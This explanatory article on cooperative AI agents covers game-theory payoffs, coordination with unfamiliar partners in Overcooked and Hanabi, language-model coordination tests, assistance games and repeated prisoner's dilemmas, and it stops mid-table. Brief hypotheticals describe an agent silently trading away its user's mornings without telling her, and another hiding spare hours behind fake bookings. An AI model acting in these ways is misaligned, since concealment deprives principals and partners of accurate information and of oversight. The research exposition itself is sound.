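# Cooperative AI agents in teams of people and machines: collaboration, negotiation and shared decisions

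## What cooperative agents are and how the field turned towards them

A cooperative AI agent is an AI system designed to reach good outcomes jointly with people and other AI systems, whereas the famous game-playing programs were designed to beat an opponent. "Agent" here means an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through messages or tools, such as a calendar or a booking system. Most such agents now run on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write ordinary language from very large amounts of text. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A mixed team, also called a hybrid or human-AI team, is a group of at least one person and at least one agent with a joint task.

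Suppose Ana and Ben are preparing a product trial with a few colleagues, and the whole team shares one test laboratory. Each has an agent that reads their calendar, books rooms and writes to people and to the other agents. The agents have to find times to meet and bargain over the laboratory's hours. Each agent works for one person, its principal, but the trial succeeds or fails for everyone. The skills the agents need depend largely on how far their principals' interests agree.

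### Common, opposed and mixed interests

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes such situations with payoff tables. In each table below, Ana's agent chooses the row and Ben's agent chooses the column. The first number in a cell is Ana's payoff, and the second is Ben's.

In a common-interest game all parties get the same payoff, so the only problem is coordination. Choosing a day to meet is an example, if both days suit both people equally well:

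| | Ben's agent: Tuesday | Ben's agent: Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent: Tuesday | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana's agent: Thursday | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a zero-sum game one party gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose Ana and Ben both need every hour the laboratory has next week, and a firm claim against a modest one shifts two hours:

| | Ben's agent: modest claim | Ben's agent: firm claim |
|---|---|---|
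| Ana's agent: modest claim | 0, 0 | -2, 2 |
| Ana's agent: firm claim | 2, -2 | 0, 0 |

No agreement can help both of them here, because the total never changes.

Most of working life is a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Say that Ana and Ben have each reserved more laboratory time than they need on some days and less on others. An agent cooperates if it releases its spare hours to a common pool. It defects if it keeps them and draws on the pool as well:

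| | Ben's agent: cooperate | Ben's agent: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana's agent: defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben's agent cooperates, Ana's agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Ben's agent defects, Ana's gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Ana's agent does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true of Ben's. Both agents therefore defect, and each principal ends up with 1 when both could have had 3.

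Three terms from bargaining theory describe what they have missed. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, such as the move from 1 point each to 3 each. Moving from 5 and 0 to 3 each doesn't qualify, even if it looks fairer, because Ana loses 2 points. Surplus is the value an agreement creates beyond what the parties would have without it. Here the agreement gives them 6 points in total instead of 2, so the surplus is 4. A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would still accept, given its best alternative. Here it is 1 for each side, because an agent that defects is sure of at least 1 point.

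Pure conflict is rare among possible games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a taxonomy of the simplest games, which have two players with two options each. Ranking the outcomes by each player's preference yields 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player makes pure conflict rarer still, since two of the three can usually gain by joining forces against the other.

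### From opponents to partners

AI research nevertheless became famous for games of pure conflict. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, and poker programs overtook professionals soon afterwards. Such games appealed to researchers partly because of their mathematics. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a computer can find one efficiently, and a player who follows it is guaranteed at least a known average payoff against any opponent. If there are several equilibria, it does not matter which one each player has learned.

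That last property no longer holds when an agent has to coordinate with a partner. In the meeting table above, "both Tuesday" and "both Thursday" are equally good equilibria, but an agent that has learned to choose Tuesday scores 0 with a partner that has learned to choose Thursday. An agent can therefore score perfectly with copies of itself but fail with an unfamiliar partner.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed studying this difficulty through the card game Hanabi. Players work as one team to score up to 25 points, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. The team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of every card it has to play. People get round the limit by asking why a partner gave a hint. A player who hears only that one card is red may conclude that it is safe to play, because the hint would otherwise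 have been wasted. The learning methods that Bard and colleagues tried did reasonably well with copies of themselves, though worse than the best hand-written programs, and were unreliable in teams that had not practised together.

Carroll et al. (2019, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*) found a similar gap in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where agents trained only with copies of themselves did worse when paired with people. In Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, partners also come into conflict. Meta's agent Cicero played it in 2022, negotiating in English.

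To estimate how far earlier research had tilted towards conflict, Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort the multi-agent papers that different fields cite. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), around 10–15% of these citations went to work on conflicting interests, against 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They acknowledge that the sorting was crude, and the shares are not large, but the differences suggest that the tilt was specific to machine learning rather than common to all research on interacting agents. Specialists in multi-agent systems had worked on automated negotiation since the 1990s, and Sarit Kraus had argued in 1997 that the field should study mixed motives as well as pure common interest.

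### The 2020 research programme

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by eight researchers, most of them at DeepMind, brought this work together under one name. It defines the field as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and distinguishes it from AI alignment, the effort to make a system want what its principal wants. The paper calls alignment a "vertical" problem, between a principal and a machine, such as whether Ana's agent serves Ana. Cooperative AI focuses mainly on "horizontal" problems, between principals whose interests both count, such as whether Ana and Ben can reach a good arrangement through their agents. It takes the parties' preferences as given and studies what they can achieve together.

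The programme names four capacities, and a small game shows what each is for.

Understanding means taking proper account of the consequences of actions and of what others will do, believe and want. For example, two researchers are choosing a topic. One always prefers topic C, and the other is happy with either topic as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher does not know her colleague's preference, she may pick D, and both lose. Knowing that preference is enough for her to pick C and solve the problem.

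Agents need to communicate when a game has several equilibria and knowing the payoffs isn't enough to choose between them. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter loses 1.2, and a hunter who goes for hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Each will hunt stag only if confident that the other will. Saying "stag" helps because a hunter who expects to be believed does best by hunting stag.

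Communication is less effective when interests conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Either may announce that they will drive straight on, and either may pretend not to have heard. Commitment, the ability to make a promise or threat that others can rely on, helps. The prisoner's dilemma shows this most clearly, since both sides already know every payoff and further discussion changes nothing. If Ana's agent could bind itself to cooperate exactly when Ben's does, Ben's agent would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it would cooperate.

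Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that make the other capacities work or change the game itself. Suppose the project team adopts a rule that takes 3 points from a defector. Defecting now yields 2 against a cooperator and -2 against another defector, while cooperating still yields 3 and 0 respectively. Cooperating is better in both cases, so the dilemma disappears, provided somebody can detect defection and collect the penalty. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing such institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. They also warn that better cooperation can hurt outsiders, as when sellers collude on prices.

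The programme quickly found money and a wider audience. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary from GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe worked, says the paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation. In 2021 Dafoe, Kate Larson and four co-authors made the case again in *Nature*. The University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary* quotes their call for more work on cooperative games, norms and social tools. Those tools include AI that helps people cooperate with one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's account of a retreat, published in October 2025, mentions language models that mediate between people to find consensus.

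### What a person needs from a machine teammate

An older line of research, which started from cockpits, control rooms and robots, studied what makes a machine tolerable to work with. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and must be able to redirect it. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) added in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that people and agents must be able to predict one another. They also described a "Basic Compact", an often tacit agreement to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out.

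Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned this into three requirements for designers, each of which runs in both directions:

- Observability: an agent makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to others. It can also read the signals that others give.
- Predictability: its actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own, and it takes their likely actions into account in turn.
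- Directability: others can steer it, and it can steer them. Steering covers orders and the assignment of roles, and also suggestions and warnings.

Klein and colleagues describe what happens without them in aircraft when automation compensates for ice on a wing but doesn't alert the crew. The crew doesn't notice the problem until the system nears the limit of what it can correct, and then has to take over late and unprepared. Ana would be in a similar position if her agent had been trading away her mornings for weeks to keep the schedule intact without telling her.

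Johnson and colleagues call for only as much of each property as the joint work needs, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. The requirements can also conflict. Klein and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps adapting to its user may become harder to predict, and the user may then hesitate to adapt in return. Their paper argues from principles and cases, not from a controlled experiment, so it is better evidence of where teams break down than of how much any one remedy helps. It also assumes goals that are at least partly aligned. Game theory covers conflicts of interest more fully, but its payoff tables leave out what Ana can see on her screen.

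### What language models changed

In 2020 most negotiating software still depended on a fixed protocol that set the form of each message, when an agent could send it and what it meant. Two programs could bargain if their designers had agreed on the protocol beforehand. The languages that agents developed through training were usually quite unlike human language. Dafoe and colleagues thought that perhaps the greatest challenge in communication was building common ground between humans and machines, the shared background that lets a message make sense.

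Language models removed much of that barrier. An agent can now say almost anything to almost any partner. Ana's agent can write to Ben, to Ben's agent and to an outside supplier in English, with no protocol agreed in advance. It can explain why Thursday matters, ask what Ben would want in exchange, and propose a deal that nobody had listed as an option, but it can also bluff.

However, fluency has not given agents the other capacities. *CooperBench* (January 2026), a study of coding agents, found that agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. The paper suggests that cooperation with people may draw on the same coordination abilities, but this is a hypothesis that a comparison between agents cannot establish. The study also tested the models available at the time, and stronger ones have appeared since.

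### How far the field has moved

Researchers have continued to train models through competition. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models on two-player zero-sum games against copies of themselves and reports that this improves their reasoning across several model architectures. *GameSmith* (October 2026) is about scaling zero-sum self-play with synthesised games. Some testing is competitive too. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that Google DeepMind was adding poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, to a benchmarking platform that had begun with chess.

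None of this is necessarily bad for cooperation, since counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker research, later improved results in mixed-motive games. But it does limit how far one can claim that the field has turned towards cooperation. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that ideas about cooperation remain peripheral to training ever larger single models. They say developers train and grade a system against a world that does not adapt to it, whereas people, institutions and other agents do adapt once the system is in use. This is a position paper by advocates of cooperation research, one of whom, Joel Leibo, also co-wrote the 2020 programme. If anything, that makes their assessment more telling, since they had good reason to report success. Cooperation is now best described as an established research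 field with its own funding, alongside a mainstream that still trains models mostly on their own or against opponents.

Cooperation can include hard bargaining. Trivedi and colleagues use the word for the process by which a society settles on good arrangements, and they allow that competition between individuals can be part of it. The same is true of a single deal. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents can trade favours, so that points can pass from one principal to the other. Ana's agent might demand 5 of the 6 points and leave Ben with 1, his reservation value. If Ben's agent accepts, the agreement creates the full surplus of 4 and Ana keeps all of it, but it is still a Pareto improvement on mutual defection. If Ben's agent refuses, both principals get 1.

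## How an agent learns to work with an unfamiliar partner

Ana's and Ben's agents could let them down even with nothing to bargain over. In a common-interest game, an agent still has to fit its actions to a partner whose habits it may not know. Zero-shot coordination means doing this well with a partner the agent has never trained or practised with. Ana's agent needs that skill each time a new colleague joins the project. The task is even harder if only the colleague knows what counts as a good result.

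### Why self-play fails with people

In self-play, an agent learns by playing many games with a copy of itself. Once both copies happen to choose Tuesday in the meeting game and earn a reward, training makes both more likely to choose Tuesday again, and soon neither gains anything by trying Thursday. Tuesday has become a convention, a rule that works only because both follow it, and a new partner has no way of knowing it.

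In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) contrast cooperative games with zero-sum games. When an agent trains with a copy of itself in a zero-sum game, each copy earns rewards by exploiting the other's weaknesses, so both keep encountering new strategies. Two cooperating copies have no such incentive to explore once they have found a strategy that works.

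Self-play also leaves an agent unprepared for a partner's mistakes. Carroll and colleagues show this by comparing two small games. In the competitive game, planning for a perfect opponent is safe because the agent takes the branch that guarantees 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, planning for a perfect partner is risky because the agent goes for 8 points, and both players get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

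They tested the idea in their simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a loop and block each other unless both walk in the same direction. In Counter Circuit, each cook can carry onions the long way round, but the pair does better by passing them across a counter.

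Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained only with other agents with one trained with an imitation of a human player. They built the imitation by behaviour cloning, in which a program learns from recorded games which action people take in each situation. Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant.

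The lead over self-play agents was smaller with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people closed part of the gap by adapting. Self-play agents kept to one way of delivering soup even when somebody stood in the way, and people learned to step aside, which the imitation player in the simulation couldn't do. A team can therefore get a respectable score because the person has done all the adapting.

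### Training with a varied population

Recording human games for every new task is expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the recordings with a varied population of artificial partners, a method they called fictitious co-play.

The researchers first trained 32 agents separately through self-play. Each started from different random settings, so the agents could arrive at different conventions. The researchers kept three snapshots of every agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. These served as partners of different skill and required no extra training, because every agent passes through those stages. A new agent then trained with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

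The snapshots turned out to matter a great deal. This table gives the average number of soups delivered per game across the five kitchens, with three kinds of partner that the agent had not met in training:

| Partner | Full method | Only fully trained partners in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

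An agent that has worked only with experts is almost useless to a beginner. Adding more partners helped up to a point. With the imitation player, deliveries rose from 8.4 for a population of 4 partners to 10.6 for 32, but only to 10.8 for 128.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a mixture of partners. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any other agent, including one that had trained with an imitation of human play. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though only narrowly over the one trained with imitated human play (p = 0.047). It used the two cooking pots about equally, as people do, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

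Fictitious co-play leaves to chance which conventions appear in the population. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that deliberately seeks different conventions by rewarding agents for scoring badly with one another. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, CoMeDi was the only method to beat the average of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner. The margin was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the comparison covers only that kitchen.

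### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar situations

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) explains these results without assuming that the agents had learned to read their partners. A partner who moves slightly differently, or leaves a plate on an unusual counter, creates a situation that a self-play agent has never seen. The agent may then stand in a corner or pick up the same onion over and over, even when the two players' strategies are perfectly compatible.

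To separate the two explanations, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and measured their cross-play, the score when agents from separate training runs play together. They then repeated the training but started games from situations that had come up when the different agents were paired. Each agent still practised only with its own copy, so it could not learn any other agent's conventions.

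| Kitchen | Ordinary: own copy | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had no gap. The varied starts removed nearly all of the gap in Forced Coordination and cut it from 104 points to 44 in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination with strangers, and they built a new version in which players hold different information. A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, which suggests that conventions also matter there, as one would expect on a loop with two equally good directions.

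Some of the benefit of varied partners in the 2021 results may therefore have come simply from the odd situations those partners created. Carroll and colleagues had considered this possibility in 2019 and thought it unlikely, but they proposed testing it by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens and seeing whether self-play then became good enough.

Jha and colleagues did roughly that with a program that can generate about 10^17 solvable kitchens. Their agent learned across these kitchens by self-play alone, without a population of partners. They kept the five standard kitchens out of its training, then had 80 people play with it in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. It scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, both of which had trained in those kitchens. E3T adds randomness to the practice partner and learns to predict that partner's moves.

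People nevertheless rated the agent trained in many kitchens as the better partner. It bumped into them least often, and they found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. Jha and colleagues suggest that this adaptability lowers the score when the person follows a poor strategy, because the agent goes along with it. Which agent is better therefore depends on whether one judges by soups delivered or by people's ratings. In 100 newly generated kitchens, E3T and fictitious co-play scored zero, so there was no such trade-off.

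The two kinds of variety also work together. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a population of partners across many kitchens, then trained a new agent with those partners, also across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried this combination without success. Zhang, Liang and colleagues added a prediction task, in which the agent uses what it has seen so far and its own next move to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. The agent can do this well only if it also anticipates its partner's move.

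In a simpler game, where both players have to reach the same goal, the agent trained only on varied surroundings earned about half as much as the new one when partner and surroundings were both unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agent. The new agent had the highest average score in both kitchens tested, and people rated it the most adaptable. Its internal state also carried information about the partner's skill, and its behaviour changed accordingly. It dropped its onion in the nearest pot when it had a well-trained partner, relying on the partner to add more, but walked to a fuller pot when the partner was weak, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

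The result is strong but narrow, because the comparison with people covered the same two kitchens as before and left out E3T, which had outscored the earlier many-kitchens agent. The result also raises doubts about variety for its own sake. CoMeDi's partners were more varied than Zhang and colleagues' partners by Zhang and colleagues' own measure, but the agent trained with CoMeDi's partners scored lower.

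### Language models as partners

Unlike the Overcooked agents, a language model can use a written description of the task, and it has learned many human customs from text. It might therefore be able to predict which convention an unfamiliar partner would choose, or at least recognise when there isn't one.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with very small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off at no penalty, but the two have never agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5. Either player may quit for a point or less.

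Suppose Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability p. If he guesses, signalling is worth 10p - 10(1 - p) = 20p - 10 on average, so it beats the certain 5 from removing the wall only when p is above 0.75. Without a shared convention, p is 0.5 and signalling is worth nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

Several leading models did not play the safe strategy. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, although it wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to do so. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "light on" as the natural sign for a dog. Some models turned the light on for both animals, so their partner could not tell which one they had seen. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did play the safe strategy. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases,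 down from about 75%, but it then always turned the light on, as if it could rely on a convention that did not exist.

Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often when given more reasoning effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2. General ability is evidently a poor guide to this skill. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translating the game into German, also changed what several models did, although every payoff stayed the same.

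One remedy is to give both agents the same short statement of general principles for coordinating with strangers, with no rules specific to the game. With this statement, the models consistently chose the safe 5 points. This could work between Ana's agent and Ben's if their makers adopted a common text. It helps less when the partner is a new human colleague who hasn't read the text. The experiments also paired models only with other models, so they don't show how often a model and a person would choose the same convention as the natural one.

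People also change with experience, which a single game cannot capture. *NestRL* (2026) tests GPT-6.1 in Overcooked with the same partner for five games in a row. The model receives a summary of what both cooks did in the earlier games, and some partners also adjust their play. This is closer to office work, where Ana changes her habits to suit her agent while the agent is still learning them.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

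If a language model could behave like a typical person, developers could train other agents with it and recruit fewer volunteers. Justus and Baber (*LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, 2025) tested whether models behave this way in a stag hunt game played on a small grid. They gave models the distances between hunters and animals in 15 positions, then compared the models' choices with those of 30 people and of expert judges.

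They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, scored 0.60 against the experts, while the 30 people scored 0.07. Justus and Baber take the model's score as support for using such models as human proxies, but it is evidence against using them as practice partners for an agent that will work with ordinary people. An agent that practises with a partner so much more expert than ordinary people may work as badly with a beginner as the Overcooked agents that had practised only with fully trained partners.

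When Justus and Baber told the models to be risk-averse or risk-seeking, the models' choices shifted and covered more of the variation among the participants. Developers still have to know which kinds of people to simulate, and in what proportions.

### When only the person knows the goal

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows what counts as success. In Overcooked, success means making soup, and the points are the same for everybody, but real people have different tastes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, although it takes more steps. A fictitious co-play agent has trained only with partners who make onion soup, because self-play finds the most efficient recipe. It therefore spoils the cook's soup by doing what its training rewarded. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge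 that their method needs a known and fixed reward and does not infer what a person prefers.

An assistance game builds that uncertainty into the problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It consists of:

- a set of states s, such as the current contents of everyone's calendar;
- a set of actions h for the person and a set of actions a for the agent;
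- a rule T(s' | s, h, a) for how likely each next state s' is, given the present state and both actions;
- a parameter θ that describes what the person wants, and which only the person knows;
- a reward R(s, h, a; θ), which both parties receive;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which is the agent's initial guess about the person;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

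Both parties try to maximise the same quantity, the expected sum of γ^t R(s, h, a; θ) over all time steps t, but they have different information.

This produces useful behaviour without any special rule. The agent gains by watching Ana, since her actions are evidence about θ. It also gains by asking when the answer could change its plan, and by leaving things alone when a mistake would be hard to undo. Ana has a reason to teach the agent, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a person can do better by choosing actions that inform the agent than by doing what would be best if it weren't watching. For example, Ana might decline a late meeting she could easily have attended, so that her agent learns early that she wants her evenings free.

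However, the agent can learn from Ana's actions only by assuming how they relate to her wishes, which is a weak point in the model because people make mistakes. A common assumption is that the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value to the person. The person nearly always picks the best option if β is large and picks at random if β is 0.

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that Ana prefers mornings or afternoons for meetings. The preferred time is worth 1 to her and the other 0. She books one morning meeting. With β = 3, someone who prefers mornings would book one 95% of the time, so the agent becomes 95% sure that she prefers mornings. With β = 0.5, it becomes only 62% sure. If Ana chooses carelessly (β = 0.5) but the agent assumes she chooses carefully (β = 3), it will be 95% sure of her preference when it should be only 62% sure.

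Systematic errors are worse, because more data doesn't correct them. Ana may book mornings just because the calendar lists them first. With β = 3, a second morning booking raises the agent's confidence that she prefers mornings above 99%, even though she may not. Carroll and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their kitchens. A planner with an exact model of its simulated partner did well, but with a slightly wrong model it got stuck in loops.

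Computing a solution is also difficult, since the agent has to plan over everything the person might want and everything it might still learn. The model doesn't eliminate conventions either. If a designer solves the game by training the agent and a simulated person together, the two may develop signals that no real user knows. The standard version also keeps θ fixed, but people's preferences change with experience. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who accepts an assistant's suggestions quickly at first, wants explanations after some bad ones, and relaxes again once the assistant has proved reliable.

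### Ask or act

Much of the daily work of an assistant comes down to whether it should ask. Suppose the right action is worth 10 to Ana and a wrong one -10, while a question costs her c in time and interruption. The agent's best guess is right with probability p. Acting at once is then worth 10p - 10(1 - p) on average, or 20p - 10. If Ana's answer settles the matter, asking is worth 10 - c. Asking pays when

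10 - c > 20p - 10, which is the same as 20(1 - p) > c.

With c = 2, the agent should ask when p is below 0.9 and act without asking when p is above it. Asking is worth 8, while acting is worth 6 at p = 0.8 and 9 at p = 0.95.

The threshold for acting without asking rises when a mistake does more harm. If a wrong action loses 90 instead of 10, for example because the agent has bought a ticket that Ana can't return, the agent should ask when 100(1 - p) > c. With c still at 2, it should ask unless it is at least 98% sure. The threshold falls when Ana's answers are less reliable. If her reply leads to the right action only 95% of the time and a wrong action again loses 10, the agent should ask when 20(0.95 - p) > c, which lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.85.

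The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. The agent that assumed Ana was careful became 95% sure that she prefers mornings, so it acts without asking and expects 9 points. If the correct figure was 62%, acting is worth only about 2.4 points, and asking would have brought 8. The models that signalled with the light made a similar mistake, since removing the wall, like asking, in effect means accepting a loss in exchange for certainty.

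Whether the agent should make the decision at all, once it knows what Ana wants, is a separate matter.

### Training assistants to find out what people want

For years assistance games stayed small because they were hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, tackles a much larger one. In the block-building game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a structure without being told which of more than 10^400 possible structures is the goal. The method extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which looks ahead by simulating many continuations of a game. AssistanceZero adds a neural network that predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn a reward, so the assistant can plan while still unsure of the goal.

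It outperformed both imitation learning and reinforcement learning without such planning. In a study with people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This is good evidence that a machine can handle an assistance game of realistic size. But the assistant learns about the goal mainly by watching someone place blocks, and office work rarely provides such frequent evidence of what someone wants.

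In conversation, the obstacle is partly how developers train language models. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual methods score single replies by how much people like them. A clarifying question may please the user less than an immediate answer, even if it leads to a better result later, so training on immediate approval does little to encourage such questions. Their paper, which grew out of a workshop with 70 participants, makes this argument without providing evidence for it.

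*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a possible reply during training by simulating how the conversation might continue, with another language model playing the user. The reply's score depends on how the whole conversation turns out, including how well the task went and how much of the user's effort it took. A question that prevents three rounds of corrections can therefore score higher than a fluent guess.

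They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and tested it on writing documents, programming and mathematics. On average, it did 18.5% better on the tasks than the comparison models, and other language models judged it 46.3% more interactive. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. The results with people are stronger evidence, because a language model had also played the user in training, and a simulated user may be clearer and more patient than a real one. The time saved is modest, but it shows that asking more questions need not take longer.

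Shao, Samuel and colleagues tested collaboration during longer tasks in *Collaborative Gym* (2025). Their framework lets a person and an agent work on the same material without taking turns. Either can edit the document, send a message or wait for the other. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing tables of data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The agents ran on 2024 models such as GPT-4o. Real users preferred the collaborating agents' results to those of fully autonomous agents in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work.

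Travel plans depend heavily on personal taste, which may be why the advantage was largest there. The agents still sometimes communicated poorly and lost track of what the person was doing, though newer models may do better. The win rates also exclude sessions that ended without a finished product, so they miss cases in which working together prevented the team from finishing.

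## What sustains cooperation when interests partly conflict

An assistant that learns Ana's preferences still has to deal with Ben's agent, which may request the same laboratory hours. In their prisoner's dilemma, predicting the partner more accurately doesn't help, because defecting is the best reply to every prediction. Both agents therefore defect, and each principal gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The situation has to change so that defecting leaves a principal worse off than cooperating.

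### When repetition is enough

The simplest change is for the agents to meet again. Suppose they face the same choice every week and both use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other agent defects and then defecting for good.

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5 points here), R is the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), and P is the payoff for mutual defection (1). The weight an agent gives next week's payoff relative to this week's is δ, which lies between 0 and 1. δ can also stand for the probability that there will be a next week.

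An agent that keeps cooperating earns R every week, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + ... = R / (1 - δ).

An agent that defects now earns T once and P in every later week, which is worth

T + δP / (1 - δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 - δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T - R) / (T - P).

For Ana's and Ben's agents, the threshold is (5 - 3) / (5 - 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting 9. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. A bigger temptation raises the threshold. If T were 9, δ would have to be at least 0.75.

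Repetition fails to sustain cooperation if both agents know when it ends, as in a project with a fixed end date. In the last week, nobody can punish a defection afterwards, so both agents defect. They will do so whatever happens in the week before, so they have no reason to cooperate in that week either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the start.

Grim trigger also can't cope with mistakes. If each agent appears to defect by accident in 1% of weeks, cooperation has a 33% chance of ending for good within 20 weeks. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and did very well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, is more forgiving. But after one accident, two agents using it take turns defecting and average 2.5 points instead of 3. Both strategies also require each agent to see what the other did. If Ben's agent can hide spare hours behind fake bookings, Ana's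 agent can't detect the defection and respond to it.

### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compare repetition with three other arrangements. All of them leave the agents as selfish as before.

Reputation can sustain cooperation when partners change, as repeated interaction does when they stay the same. Ana's agent deals with a different team each week, looks up how that team treated others, and cooperates only if the team is in good standing. If every later partner sees a defection and responds by defecting, cooperation requires the same minimum δ as under grim trigger.

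A bad record can be hard to interpret. An agent that refuses to share with a known free-rider helps sustain cooperation, but its record now shows a defection. Others can tell it apart from a real free-rider only if they know who its partner was and what that partner had done before. Agents that cooperate with everybody also cause trouble, since they leave the burden of punishing free-riders to others. Reputation doesn't work at all if an agent can come back under a new name.

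A mediator is a third party that acts for those who choose to delegate to it. It publishes its plan in advance, each agent decides whether to delegate, and the mediator then acts according to who has done so. A suitable plan for the laboratory is to cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of one that delegates alone:

| | Ben's agent: delegate | Ben's agent: cooperate alone | Ben's agent: defect alone |
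|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent: delegate | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
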